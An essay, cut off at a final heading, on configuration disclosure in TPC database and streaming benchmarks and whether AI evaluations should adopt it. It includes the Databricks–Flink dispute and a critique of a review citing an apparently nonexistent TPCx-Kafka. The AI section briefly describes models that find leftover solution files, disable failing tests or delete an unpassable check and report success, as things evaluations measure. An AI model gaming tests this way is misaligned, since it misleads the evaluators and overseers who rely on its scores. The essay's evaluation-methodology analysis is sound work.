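# Configuration disclosure in streaming and database benchmarks, and whether AI evaluations should adopt it

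## Streaming benchmarks, AI evaluations and what it takes to reproduce a result

A benchmark is a standard test that lets people compare computer systems by a number. Engineers use benchmarks to compare databases and the systems that process live data, and AI developers use them to compare models. In both fields, the number depends on the hardware, software versions, settings and workload as well as the product being tested. Configuration disclosure means publishing those details with the result. Companies that publish database results through the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body, have to do this. AI evaluation has no settled practice of this kind. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning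 to emerge".

### A payment feed

Suppose a bank wants to catch fraudulent payments as they happen. Each payment becomes an event, a record that something happened. The sample event in Apache Kafka's *Introduction* has the key "Alice", the value "Made a payment of $200 to Bob" and a timestamp. The bank's apps send such events to Kafka, a message broker, which is software that stores events and passes them to the programs that need them.

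Kafka groups the events under a topic, here "payments", and splits the topic into partitions spread over several servers. All events with the same key go to the same partition, and Kafka delivers them in the order it wrote them. Alice's payments therefore stay in sequence while another server handles someone else's. Kafka can also keep several copies of each partition on different servers. The number of copies is called the replication factor, and three is common in production. With a single copy, Kafka would have less to write and send, but the bank could lose payments if a disk died. If one company benchmarks Kafka with one copy and another uses three, Kafka does more work per payment in the second test, but a reader who sees only the final scores can't tell.

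The fraud check runs in a stream processor, which computes on events as they arrive. The bank might use Apache Flink, whose developers describe it as an engine for stateful computations over data streams. "Stateful" means that Flink keeps information from one event to the next. To detect that Alice has made eleven payments in ten minutes, it has to keep a running count for each customer.

Throughput is the number of events a system processes per second, and there are at least two ways to measure it. The streaming benchmark *ShuffleBench* (2024) supports both. Ad-hoc throughput is the rate at which the system processes events when the tester sends at least as much data as it can handle. Sustainable throughput is the highest load the system can carry without missing its performance goals. Karimov, Rabl and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Distributed Stream Data Processing Systems*, use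 a stricter criterion for sustainable throughput, which is that delays must not keep growing. They start each system at a very high event rate and lower the rate until the queue of waiting events stops getting longer.

Latency is the delay between an event and its result, and the measurement depends on when the clock starts. In Karimov and colleagues' example of a cash machine, event-time latency starts when the customer presses the button, while processing-time latency starts when the event reaches the stream processor, so it leaves out any time the event spent waiting in a queue. Increasing throughput can also increase latency. A system that collects events into batches can usually process more of them per second, but the early events in each batch have to wait.

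Average latency is a poor guide to the slowest cases, which engineers call tail latency and describe with percentiles. *A Comprehensive Benchmarking Analysis of Fault Recovery in Stream Processing Frameworks* (2024), for instance, reports the median, the 90th percentile and the 99th. If the 99th percentile is two seconds, 99 payments in 100 clear the fraud check within two seconds. At 100,000 payments per second, about 1,000 payments every second would take longer than that.

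### What a score describes, and who the TPC is

The system under test is everything whose performance the score describes. It excludes the equipment that applies the test, such as the program that generates fake payments, but the boundary isn't always obvious. *A Survey of Stream Processing System Benchmarks*, by Yue, Boissier and Rabl, reviews 27 benchmark efforts and finds that most feed in their data through Kafka or straight from a generator. If Kafka is in the path and runs slowly, it can limit the measured speed of a faster stream processor such as Flink. Karimov and colleagues point to a widely used Yahoo benchmark in which Kafka and the data store Redis turned out to be the bottleneck, so the results partly reflected those two systems and not just the stream processors being compared.

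The TPC exists to settle such matters by rule. The industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form it on 10 August 1988, according to TPC's *Omri Serlin* (2001). It is a non-profit, but nearly all of the 23 full members listed in TPC's *Who We Are* sell hardware or software, among them Dell, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Three research institutions are associate members, which under TPC rules may attend meetings but not vote. So the vendors write the rules under which they compete. That is a conflict of interest on its face, but it also means that the people drafting the rules know how benchmarks can be gamed, and that each has a reason to check the others' numbers.

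The TPC lists no benchmark for Kafka. The closest is TPCx-IoT, in which a system stores large volumes of sensor readings and answers queries about them. In December 2025 the database company Timecho published a TPCx-IoT result of 24,653,819 readings per second, at $19.76 per thousand readings per second. Multiplying the two gives a price of roughly $487,000 for the servers, storage, network, software and three years of maintenance. The score describes that whole installation, tuned in one particular way. Shortening it to "Timecho handles 24 million readings a second" leaves out the installation, its tuning and its price.

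### One coding task

AI scores are easily shortened in the same way. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an example task in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The model has to fix a security hole that lets an intruder log in to a web application by leaving the password field empty.

The evaluator first picks a model snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), identified by name and date. A model only turns text into more text, so the evaluator also needs a harness, the software that presents the task, gives the model tools and collects its answer. The harness starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, which might tell the model to run the tests before it finishes. The tools in this example let the model read files, edit them and run tests. The model writes a request to see the login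 code, the harness sends back the file, the model writes an edit, and the harness applies it. This continues until the model stops or reaches a limit.

Sampling settings control how the software picks each token, a word or piece of a word, from the probabilities the model assigns. The best-known setting, temperature (T), sharpens or flattens these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At zero, the software always picks the likelier token. One different token early on can lead the model to open a different file and end with a different repair. Even at temperature zero, output can vary between runs, for example because of how the provider groups requests on its machines.

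The inference budget is the number of tokens or attempts, or the amount of time or money, that a model may use on a task. The number of attempts can change the reported score substantially. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time on each independent try, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Anthropic uses the 42% figure to show how demanding reliability is. An evaluator could correctly report 98%, 75% or 42% for the same agent, because each figure measures something different.

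Finally, a grader scores the result. In Anthropic's example, test programs check that the repaired application rejects empty and missing passwords, and a second model can judge the quality of the code. A model used as a grader has its own snapshot, prompt and sampling settings.

Anthropic holds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together. It distinguishes an agent harness, which lets the model act, from an evaluation harness, which runs, records and grades the tasks. In the TPC's terms, the agent harness would belong to the system under test, and the evaluation harness would be test equipment. The two overlap, however, because by Anthropic's definitions both help supply tools. If a report uses only the word "harness", readers can't tell which one is meant.

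So far, the login task has been a capability evaluation, which measures how well a model can do something. Safety evaluations measure other things. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, from safeguard tests, which probe a system for weaknesses with adversarial inputs. The paper is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links AI evaluation bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The login task could be adapted for either kind of test. For a propensity evaluation, evaluators might include a check that no honest repair can pass and count how often the model deletes the check and reports success. For a safeguard test, they might ask the model to break into somebody else's login page and, if it refuses, rephrase the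 request to see whether it complies. Some tests are hard to classify as either capability or safety evaluations. For example, governments test hacking ability, which is a capability, because they worry about misuse.

The right settings depend on what the evaluation measures. An evaluator testing what a model can do may need to adapt the prompt to that model. The International Network points out that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities. An evaluator measuring how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use has to be much more careful about such tuning, because the tuned prompt may produce behaviour that ordinary users would never see.

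### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society of computer science, has standard terms for getting the same result when a test is run again. Ferro and Kelly's *SIGIR Initiative to Implement ACM Artifact Review and Badging* describes a policy that covers repeatability, reproducibility and replicability. In the ACM's current usage, a result is repeatable if the same team gets it again with the same setup, reproducible if a different team gets it with the same setup, and replicable if a different team gets it with its own setup. The ACM swapped the last two terms in 2020 to match other sciences, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains, so "replicated" in a computing paper from 2019 may well mean what the ACM now calls "reproduced".

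The ACM asks for agreement "with stated precision", and the precision one can expect differs between the two examples. The bank's engineers can check repeatability by running the payment feed twice and changing nothing in between. The TPC's TPCx-IoT specification (2025) requires two runs with no retuning or restart between them, and counts the lower score. If the coding agent attempts 100 tasks, with a 90% chance of success on half of them and a 50% chance on the rest, its expected score is 70. If the attempts are independent, the standard deviation from chance is about four points, so one run at 66 and another at 74 would be unremarkable. A score of "70%" from a single run is therefore less precise than it looks.

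A result is reproducible if an outsider can repeat the test and get the same result. For the payment feed, a rival company would buy the same servers, install the same versions of Kafka and Flink, copy the settings and compare the throughput. The TPC wants its disclosure reports to contain enough for a reader to do that. For the coding agent, the outsider needs the snapshot, the prompts, the harness code and the budget. The International Network also tells evaluators to record which provider served the model, since two providers may run the same model with different limits on text length or with weights stored at lower precision. Anyone with the money can buy a server, but for most frontier models an outsider can only rent access, and only for as long as the developer keeps that snapshot available.

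In a replication, another team tests the same finding with its own setup. It might write a new payment generator and fraud check, run them on other hardware, and see whether Flink still beats the competing system. The team wouldn't expect to match the original number of payments per second, so it would try to replicate only the comparison. Likewise, a second team could write new security tasks and a new harness, and see whether the same model wins again. A replication needs less of the original configuration than a reproduction does, but if it fails, people need the original settings to work out why.

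### Validity

None of this shows that the test is valid, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. In the payment feed example, suppose the system is overloaded and the engineers start the clock when a payment reaches Flink. If Alice's payment waits 30 seconds in a queue before reaching Flink and then takes 50 milliseconds to process, the engineers report 50 milliseconds. Another team with the same setup will get 50 milliseconds too, so the result is reproducible, but it understates Alice's wait by a factor of about 600. This common error is called coordinated omission, and Karimov and colleagues separate their two kinds of latency partly to avoid it.

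AI evaluations fail in comparable ways. The International Network warns of models that find solution files left in the test environment or switch off the tests they fail. If the file is still there on a rerun, the inflated score may well come back. Scores can also be too low. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that found a problem with tasks that require a script but don't specify where to save it, although the tests check one particular location. A capable agent can fail such a task on every run. People can also claim too much for a test that works as designed. NIST gives the example of mathematical reasoning, a capability that people often claim based on benchmarks that measure something else.

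Disclosure can help with validity only indirectly, by giving readers a chance to spot flaws in a test. A reader might find one by learning where timing started or by reading the record of what the model did. Replication also helps, since a finding that disappears when another team writes its own tasks may have depended on the original tasks. But documenting every setting of a bad test doesn't make it valid, even if an auditor confirms that the document is accurate.

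We therefore have to judge the TPC's rules by what they can do, which is mainly to let outsiders check and recreate a result. For AI, the questions are which of the disclosure and audit rules would help the people who rely on evaluations, and which assume something that frontier models lack, such as a fixed configuration that anyone can buy.

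## What a TPC disclosure report must contain

The TPC's disclosure rules vary between benchmarks. TPCx-IoT is a convenient model because its current specification, version 2.1.2 of March 2025, is only 34 pages long and companies have recently published results under it. The test sponsor, the company that runs the test and publishes the result, must release a full disclosure report with each result. The report should let an interested reader evaluate the result and, if necessary, recreate it.

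### The workload and the kit

In TPCx-IoT, a database acts as a gateway, the layer of servers between sensors in the field and a company's data centre. The TPC specification's example is electric power stations with 200 types of sensor. Each record contains a station, a sensor name, a timestamp and a reading, and is padded to one kilobyte. The database must write every record to storage that keeps its contents without power, and keep at least two copies. A sponsor therefore can't gain speed by keeping a single copy, as a tester could with Kafka.

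While records arrive, the test program also sends queries. Each query picks a sensor at random and fetches its readings from the five seconds just before the query and from a random five-second period in roughly the half hour before that. The database has to answer these queries without falling behind on the incoming data.

The sponsor decides how many records to send. The score, in IoTps, is the number of records divided by the seconds the system took to ingest them. For example, the South Korean standards body TTA's *TPC Express Benchmark IoT Full Disclosure Report* (2025) describes a test of the database Machbase that TTA ran with the server maker Supermicro. The system ingested 33 billion records in 1,944.719 seconds, which gives 16,969,032.54 IoTps.

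Every sponsor has to run the TPC's benchmark kit, which anyone can download after accepting a licence. The kit includes a driver program that presents the workload, Java code that applies the load, and scripts that set up the test, take an inventory of the system and validate the run. Sponsors may not change the Java code. They may make minor changes to the scripts without approval if a particular operating system or storage system requires them and the script's logic stays the same, such as correcting a command that has a different name on the sponsor's version of Linux. Major changes, such as making a script skip a step, need the TPC's approval first.

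The kit ends each test with a run report, which gives the kit's version, the number of records ingested, the number of copies kept and a set of checksums. A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character of the file almost certainly changes the string. TTA lists checksums for three key files and states that it did not modify the kit. A rival who doubts this can download version 2.1.2, compute the checksums and compare them with TTA's.

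If the specification and the kit disagree, the kit takes precedence. For example, the specification gave the query period as 30 seconds until 2021, when the TPC corrected it to match the five seconds used in the kit. Anyone who had rebuilt the test from the specification before then would have run a different workload.

The kit isn't entirely neutral, because it needs separate client code for each database and the vendors help write it. The March 2025 release included changes by Timecho to the code for its own database, and a change by TTA to optimise the code for Machbase, which TTA later tested. So a sponsor can improve the client code for its preferred database, but only by getting the change into an official release. The TPC then lists the change in the specification's revision history, where competitors can see it.

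### Settings, hardware and versions

The sponsor must finish any manual tuning before the first run and disclose all of it. The disclosure must cover every customer-adjustable option that the sponsor changed from its default in the servers, storage, network equipment, operating system, file system and other software, as well as the compiler options. If the sponsor set an option more than once, the disclosure must show when it did so and what the new value was.

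The sponsor must publish both the configuration values and the scripts or text it used to set them. It must also include the source code of any component that isn't commercially available, such as a home-made set-up script. The TPC wants enough detail about the hardware for somebody else to rebuild the test environment. The table compares the main requirements with what TTA disclosed.

| The sponsor must disclose | In TTA's report |
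|---|---|
| Sponsor and partners | TTA and Supermicro |
| Servers and processors | 7 servers, each with one 192-core AMD EPYC 9965; 1,344 cores and 2,688 threads in total |
| Memory | 768 GB per server |
| Disks | One 480 GB and eight 3.84 TB solid-state drives per server |
| Network | One 200-gigabit switch, with the network cards in each server |
| Location of software and data | All servers run the database's "broker" and "warehouse" components; two also run its "coordinator" |
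| Software versions | Machbase 8.0.50, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.5 |
| Changed settings and the scripts that set them | In a separate archive of supporting files |
| Diagrams of the measured and priced systems | One diagram, and a statement that the two systems are the same |
| Run report from the kit | Summary of both runs, with the full version in the archive |

The sponsor must include diagrams of both the measured system, which it tested, and the priced system, which a customer would buy, and describe any differences between them. The two can differ if, for instance, a disk has gone off the market since the test and the sponsor has substituted an equivalent one. The disclosure requirement keeps sponsors from measuring one machine and quoting the price of another without saying so.

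TTA's 27-page report lists the three monitors it bought but none of the settings it changed. It refers readers to the archive for those, so the report alone doesn't show how TTA tuned the database. In its general policies, the TPC (2024) treats the report and the supporting files together as the record from which another member could recreate the result, and it requires the supporting files to be machine-readable. This is sensible, since an engineer repeating the test would rather have the actual configuration files than a printed list.

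Listing only the changes from the defaults keeps disclosure short, but it works only if the reader knows what the defaults were. Suppose a database has 400 settings and the sponsor changes 12. A reader can recover the other 388 by installing the same version. If the next version doubles the default size of the memory cache, someone who installs that version and applies the same 12 changes will have a different configuration and may get a different score.

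The TPC requires a version number that uniquely identifies the product a customer can order, such as "Machbase 8.0.50" rather than just "Machbase". The sponsor can also publish a complete list of settings and mark the ones it changed. The list protects readers against changes in the defaults but not in the code, because two versions can behave differently with identical settings. Suppliers issue fixes throughout a product's life, so some changes are unavoidable. If the accumulated changes lower the score by more than 2%, the sponsor has to validate the result again.

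All of this depends on the product staying the same under its version number. A company that hosts its product and sells access over the internet, as most frontier AI developers do, can change a default without customers installing a new version. A list of the customer's changes to the defaults would then no longer identify the configuration.

Under the TPC policies, other sponsors may copy the tuning and application code in a sponsor's full disclosure report for their own TPC tests. The TPC allows this to make competition fairer and benchmarking cheaper. A company that finds a clever combination of settings gets to use it first, but it can't publish the score and keep the settings secret. The permission doesn't extend to the product itself, which copyright and other intellectual property law still protect.

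### The price

Anyone can raise throughput by buying more servers, so a speed score on its own partly measures the sponsor's budget. For this reason the sponsor of a TPCx-IoT result also has to publish what the system costs, including three years of maintenance, and divide that cost by the speed:

Price-performance = 1,000 × total price ÷ IoTps

The specification contains a sample summary for an imaginary company. Its four servers cost $48,403, four storage arrays $7,952, 40 disks $32,019, the operating system and database $12,741, and two network switches $3,844, for a total of $104,959. Maintenance adds $300, and a 5% discount on everything brings the three-year cost to $99,996.13. The system ingests 390,000.99 records per second, so its three-year cost is $256.40 per thousand records per second.

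TTA's system costs $512,156.45, about five times as much as the imaginary one, and is about 44 times as fast, so its price-performance is $30.18. In a result from the same month, Timecho's system was faster and cost less per unit of speed, at $19.76.

The price list makes it hard for a sponsor to hide the size of the system or costs that it has moved from one place to another. A vendor could, for example, advertise that it needs few servers while charging a great deal for its software. In TTA's case, the database licence and support cost $267,540 after discounts, while the servers cost $171,501, so a comparison based on hardware alone would miss more than half of the total. The sponsor must price every component of the system under test, down to the monitors in TTA's case ($64.99 each), so a reader can check the list against the diagram for anything missing.

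A vendor could lower its reported price by offering a huge discount on only the benchmarked configuration and never selling it at that price. To prevent this, TPC's *Third Party Pricing Guideline* requires the total to be within 2% of what a creditworthy customer would actually pay and forbids suppliers from tailoring discounts to the benchmark. One suggested test is whether a different sales representative would offer a similar discount on a system with 5% more of some components. The TPC (2023) pricing specification also excludes temporary sales and closeouts. Maintenance must include round-the-clock support with a response within four hours, so a sponsor cannot reduce the total by leaving out repair service.

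An outsider can check the arithmetic but would have to ask for a quote to check whether the discount is genuine. The TPC prints an email address on the price sheet for customers who can't get the stated price.

### Express and enterprise benchmarks

TPCx-IoT is one of the TPC's express benchmarks, as the "x" in its name indicates. For an express benchmark, the TPC supplies the kit and the sponsor runs it. For an enterprise benchmark, the TPC specifies what the test must do, and the sponsor may have to write the program. In its January 2026 catalogue, the TPC offers source code for TPCx-IoT but not for TPC-C, an enterprise benchmark.

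TPC-C simulates a wholesale supplier that takes orders, records payments, delivers goods and checks stock. Its score, tpmC, is the number of new orders the system processes per minute while also handling the other transactions. TTA's *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (August 2026) covers a test of the Goldilocks database on a server from the Korean company Taejin. The system processed 101,552 new orders per minute for 80,000 simulated users and cost 264,485,000 won, or 2,605 won per tpmC, rounded up.

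TTA used its own test driver and worked with Taejin and the maker of Goldilocks on the implementation. Because it didn't use a standard kit, TTA has to disclose much more about the test. It supplies the source code of the transactions in an electronic appendix and prints the database settings in the report, including a 3-gigabyte log buffer. It gives the average, 90th-percentile and maximum response times for each type of transaction. For new orders, the 90th percentile is 0.103 seconds. The same page discloses an emulated display delay of 0.1 seconds, which stands in for the user's screen and explains why the response time is high for an in-memory database.

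The report also describes tests of whether the database keeps completed orders when power or a disk fails. In one test, the testers pulled both power cords from the database server while it was running at full load. They then restored the power, let the database recover and compared the number of orders in it with the number that the driver had recorded as complete. No completed orders were missing. In another test, they removed a data disk and later a log disk during a run. These tests matter for the speed score too, because a database could process orders faster if it didn't have to protect them against failures. TPCx-IoT has no equivalent. Its kit verifies the data and the number of copies, but the sponsor doesn't have to cut the power.

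The total in TTA's price sheet depends heavily on a discount. The two servers have a list price of 1,095 million won, and TTA applies a discount of 85%. At list prices, the whole system would cost about 1,490 million won, 5.6 times the published total. The TPC's rules require that other buyers be able to get the same discount, and the price-performance figure is meaningful to them only if they can. Because the report discloses the discount, readers can easily ask whether it is available to them.

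Alibaba Cloud topped the TPC list in September 2026 with about 2.06 billion tpmC, more than 20,000 times TTA's result. Its price was 0.80 yuan per tpmC, which implies a total of about 1.6 billion yuan. The TPC considers it invalid to compare prices in different currencies, so the list can't be used to judge which of the two systems is better value.

Writing and testing a program for an enterprise benchmark is expensive. Huppler (2013), a former TPC chairman, reported in *TPC Express* that official results had dwindled, even though more than six dozen papers at a leading database conference in 2012 had used a TPC benchmark as a reference. None of those papers could use an official result. People most often asked the TPC's administrator whether a kit was available, and the answer had to be no. Huppler put the list price of the hardware in a recent TPC-C test at about $600,000 and hoped an express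 test on a similar server would need only $20,000 to $25,000.

Besides cutting the programming, the original plan for the express class dropped prices and durability tests and replaced much of the audit with checks inside the kit. TPCx-IoT has restored some of these requirements. Its sponsors must publish prices, and either an auditor or a TPC board must certify each result before publication. Sponsors must also provide a full disclosure report, whereas TPC policies generally require only a summary and the log files for express results. The hardware hasn't stayed cheap either, as TTA's half-million-dollar system shows. The TPC's filing fee is small by comparison, at $500 to $750 for an express result and $1,250 to $2,500 for an enterprise one.

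A shared kit leaves the sponsor less to explain and readers less to check, but a database may do badly because the kit's code doesn't suit it. A written specification lets each vendor program the test to suit its product, but somebody then has to examine the program. I expect most people who want to compare many systems cheaply to prefer the kit.

A lighter option appeared in June 2026. The benchmarking program HammerDB (2026) saves a result file with the workload, database version, settings, system details and a profile of response times. Users can submit these files as community results through the TPC's GitHub pages. The listed contents don't include a price, so readers can't use them to judge cost as they can with a TPCx-IoT report. But the software produces the file during the test, which should take much less work than assembling a report afterwards.

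### What full disclosure leaves out

Even a certified report can contain mistakes. The summary of TTA's TPCx-IoT report labels the first run the "performance run", the one that counts. Eight pages later, the report gives that label to the second run, and then attributes the price-performance figure of $30.18 to that run too. Dividing the total price by each run's score gives $30.18 for the first run and about $29.73 for the second, which was slightly faster. The slower run counts under the TPC's rules, so the headline figures are correct and the later label is wrong. A reader can work out which run counts only because TTA published both scores and the total price.

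According to the timestamps, the measured part of the second run lasted 2,146 seconds, but TTA calculates the score from an elapsed time of 1,915 seconds. The gap is much smaller in the first run, 1,980 seconds against 1,945. The report doesn't explain these differences. The timestamps may include some preparation or checking that the kit doesn't count, and the full logs in the archive may show this. If the longer times were correct, the second run would be the slower of the two and the score would be about 15.4 million.

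Other gaps come from the rules themselves. TPCx-IoT has no latency metric, so a sponsor can comply without reporting how long the slowest queries took. The sponsor must disclose manual tuning, but the database may also retune itself between phases of the test, and the rules don't require a record of those changes. They also don't require the sponsor to report how many configurations it tried before the official runs, or how far the score drops with ordinary settings. A buyer can copy the winning configuration but can't tell how long it took to find. The "cost of ownership" on TTA's price sheet excludes electricity and staff. The report identifies the database, a commercial product, by name and version but doesn't include its code.

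The largest gap is between what TPCx-IoT tests and the work that a buyer has in mind. *SciTS* (2022), which presents a benchmark for scientific and industrial sensor data, describes TPCx-IoT's queries as too basic for many practical uses. *Benchmarking Time Series Databases with IoTDB-Benchmark for IoT Scenarios* (2019) says that TPCx-IoT doesn't test batches of readings that arrive out of order, aggregation (such as a daily average) or down-sampling, which reduces a dense series to fewer points. Both papers promote a competing benchmark, so their authors had a reason to find fault. But the current specification supports their criticism, since its queries only fetch readings from two five-second periods. A power company that wants hourly averages for every sensor could rebuild TTA's system exactly and still not know how quickly Machbase would compute them.

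## How streaming benchmark reports go wrong

Most published tests of streaming systems come from researchers and vendors who don't submit them to the TPC, so they don't have to file a disclosure report. A report may leave out a setting that affects the score. It may disclose everything, but one system may have run with settings or test code that held it back. Or it may attribute the score to a benchmark that nobody can find, so readers can't tell what the test involved. Fuller disclosure would fix an omission, but it exposes an unfair setup only if someone who knows the disadvantaged system reads the details.

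### The missing TPCx-Kafka specification

*Analysis of Design Patterns and Benchmark Practices in Apache Kafka Event-Streaming Systems* (Mohammad, 2025) reviews 42 peer-reviewed studies from 2015 to 2025 and treats TPCx-Kafka as a standard test, though nobody seems able to find a benchmark by that name. Mohammad counts 26 studies that report benchmark results: 14 that used TPCx-Kafka, six that used the Yahoo Streaming Benchmark and six that used the researchers' own scripts. Mohammad writes that even the TPCx-Kafka studies frequently omit the number of partitions or the replication factor, and that researchers seldom release their own scripts.

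There is little reason to think that TPCx-Kafka exists. Mohammad cites a specification that the TPC supposedly published in 2021, but web searches for it turn up only Mohammad's review. The TPC catalogue of 16 January 2026, about a month after the review, lists nine active benchmarks, eight obsolete ones and none under review, and none is called TPCx-Kafka. If Mohammad's claim were right, it would count against the TPC's approach, because researchers would be using a TPC benchmark and still leaving out the most basic Kafka settings.

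Other researchers don't seem to know of TPCx-Kafka either. Yue and colleagues aimed to cover the most widely adopted stream-processing benchmarks, and it isn't among their 27. *HPC-MQBench* (Mahmoodian and Kunkel, 2026) discusses earlier messaging benchmarks, including SPECjms2007, which has its own disclosure rules, but it doesn't discuss TPCx-Kafka. The TPC is interested in streaming, and the first paper at its August 2026 conference presented SECBench, a framework for testing stream processors, according to the programme (TPC, 2026). But a conference paper isn't a TPC standard, and SECBench came five years too late to be the benchmark Mohammad cites.

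Someone may still have drafted a TPCx-Kafka. The 14 studies could settle the question, but the review doesn't identify them. The 42 entries in its reference list can't be the 42 studies, since they include two books and 18 sets of slides or videos of talks, several from before 2015. Mohammad cites only the untraceable specification and a 2020 conference paper for the claim that studies omit partition counts, and neither could describe studies published up to 2025.

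The reference list contains other errors. *Kafka-ML* (2020), by Martín, Langendoerfer and colleagues, appears with the right title and first author but with three co-authors who didn't write it. *A study on Modern Messaging Systems* (2019), by Sharvari T and Sowmya Nag K, has the wrong preprint number. Both papers exist, and readers can find them by title.

The review also presents three experiments of its own, but it's unclear whether anyone ran them. The text describes tests on Kafka 3.7.0 with a single broker, while the captions of the results tables describe the figures as "simulated". Mohammad doesn't describe the processor, memory or disks. Some conclusions also go beyond the figures. Mohammad concludes that Kafka's exactly-once mode, which is meant to prevent lost and duplicated events, doesn't significantly reduce performance, but every run in that experiment used the mode, so there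 is nothing to compare it with. Another experiment varied how long Kafka's clients wait to fill a batch before sending it. Mohammad attributes large gains to waits of 5 to 10 milliseconds, but the only waits tested were 0, 5 and 20.

The review's counts and performance figures aren't usable, but its advice to report partitions, replication factor, message size and the shape of the workload still holds. That advice doesn't depend on how many studies ignore it, because other researchers have measured the effects of some of these settings.

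### What an omitted setting can hide

Mahmoodian and Kunkel, of the University of Göttingen, built a program that runs messaging benchmarks on a supercomputing cluster and tried it on 120 configurations of Kafka. Their baseline had 40 producers (the programs that send events), 40 consumers (the programs that read them), 120 partitions and 4,096-byte records. It moved 1,767 mebibytes per second, with a 99th-percentile latency of 0.27 seconds. They then changed one setting at a time.

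| Change from the baseline | Throughput | 99th-percentile latency |
|---|---|---|
| 8-kibibyte records instead of 4 | +44.1% | 11.1 seconds |
| 64 producers instead of 40 | +52.7% | 9.8 seconds |
| Waiting 80 milliseconds to fill a batch instead of 20 | +4.8% | 0.19 seconds |
| 60 partitions instead of 120 | +2.6% | 0.19 seconds |

Each row comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance. The large ones show how much readers can miss when a report omits the record size or the number of producers. Doubling the record size raised throughput by 44% in bytes per second but lowered it by 28% in records per second. A vendor could present the same change as a gain or a loss, and a reader who doesn't know the record size can't convert one figure into the other.

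The number of partitions, one of the two settings Mohammad singles out, made little difference in Mahmoodian and Kunkel's test. The test can't show what the replication factor does, because it had only one broker and therefore one copy of everything. In Mohammad's simulated figures, latency rises every time the clients wait longer to fill a batch, but in the test the longer wait went with lower latency. That is a good reason not to rely on simulated numbers, although one run on unusual hardware doesn't refute a general rule.

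This careful paper reports all 291 runs in its campaign, including repairs and reruns, which is more than the TPC asks of its sponsors, but it still has gaps. It states that the exact versions of Kafka and its client software are unavailable, and the original output of its network tests is also missing. A reader who wants to repeat the experiment has to guess the Kafka version, and with it the default value of every setting the paper doesn't list. An automatic record like HammerDB's result files would have prevented this.

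It's harder to say how often papers omit such details. Yue and colleagues compare benchmarks by type, workload, data source, systems tested and metrics, but don't count the settings that papers leave out.

### Databricks and Flink

The Yahoo Streaming Benchmark is a widely used test that imitates the analysis of online advertising. The stream processor reads advertising events from Kafka, discards the irrelevant ones, counts the rest for each campaign over fixed periods and stores the counts in Redis. A team at Yahoo published the benchmark to compare Flink with two other stream processors, Storm and Spark Streaming.

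In October 2017 Databricks, a company whose platform is built on Apache Spark, published results from a modified version of Yahoo's benchmark in which Spark had much higher throughput than Flink and Kafka Streams, Kafka's own stream-processing library. Databricks had removed Redis and generated the data for Spark and Flink in memory. These changes were reasonable because Kafka and Redis had limited the speeds in Yahoo's own experiments. But Kafka Streams still had to read its data through Kafka, which put it at a disadvantage.

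Flink's makers answered in December 2017 with Ververica's *Curious Case of the Broken Benchmark*. They had read the code Databricks used and found a mistake in the program that generated events for Flink. For each event, the program looked up an advertising campaign in a linked list. To reach the 80th item in a linked list, a program has to follow the links one by one from the first item, while in an array it can go straight there. Databricks' generator for Spark used an array. Flink was therefore waiting for events from a slow generator, and the benchmark counted the delay against Flink.

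Ververica also objected that Databricks had left a Flink setting called object reuse off, which is the default. Flink normally copies data as it passes from one processing step to the next, so that a step that alters its input can't corrupt the data other steps use. Turning on object reuse skips this copying, which is faster but can cause errors in code that isn't written for it. According to Ververica, anyone who cares about Flink's performance turns it on.

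Ververica corrected the generator, turned on object reuse and reran the test with the same version of Flink. Flink processed 4 million records per second and Spark 2.5 million, in line with Databricks' figure for Spark. Ververica doesn't report the effect of each change separately, so readers can't tell how much of Flink's result came from fixing the slow list, which was a clear mistake, and how much from object reuse, which is a matter of judgement. Databricks could fairly say that it ran Flink with the default settings, but it ran its own commercial version of Spark, which Ververica presumes was optimised.

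Databricks accepted the correction to the generator and updated its post. In a passage that Ververica quotes, Databricks had also reported that Flink could process 16 million records per second with one advertisement per campaign, but that its throughput fell by an order of magnitude with ten, while Spark and Kafka Streams were unaffected. Ververica couldn't reproduce the drop after correcting the generator. The faulty lookup would explain the drop if the list had an entry for each advertisement, since the list would then have been ten times as long. Ververica doesn't explain why Flink reached only 4 million records per second in the rerun when Databricks had measured 16 million.

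The two sides' results still disagreed. *Structured Streaming* (2018), a paper on the Spark interface that Databricks was promoting, reports that the interface can outperform Flink by up to two times and Kafka Streams by 90 times. If Spark is twice as fast as Flink in one test and Flink is 1.6 times as fast as Spark in another, the two ratios differ by a factor of 3.2. Both figures could be correct for their own setups, since "up to" refers to the best case. A buyer would need to know those setups, especially whether Kafka Streams again had to read through Kafka while the others didn't.

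A list of settings would have shown that object reuse was off, but it wouldn't have revealed the slow lookup, which was in the test program. Databricks had published the code, and Ververica, a competitor, found the lookup because it had the expertise and motive to read that code. The discovery was slow and partly luck, since Ververica at first thought the benchmark wasn't worth its time and looked into it only after Flink users asked. The TPC's shared kits reduce the risk of missing such flaws, because competitors can inspect the load generator before anyone publishes a score.

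Ververica wanted neutral third parties to run benchmarks or, failing that, the makers of every tested system to be involved. It also suggested retiring the Yahoo benchmark, which it compared to testing a database with a single query. It cited the TPC's TPC-H and TPC-DS as benchmarks that at least try to cover a broad range of work. Ververica had an interest in these changes, having just lost a widely promoted comparison, but it published its own code so that others could repeat the test in about 20 minutes.

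### Redpanda and Kafka

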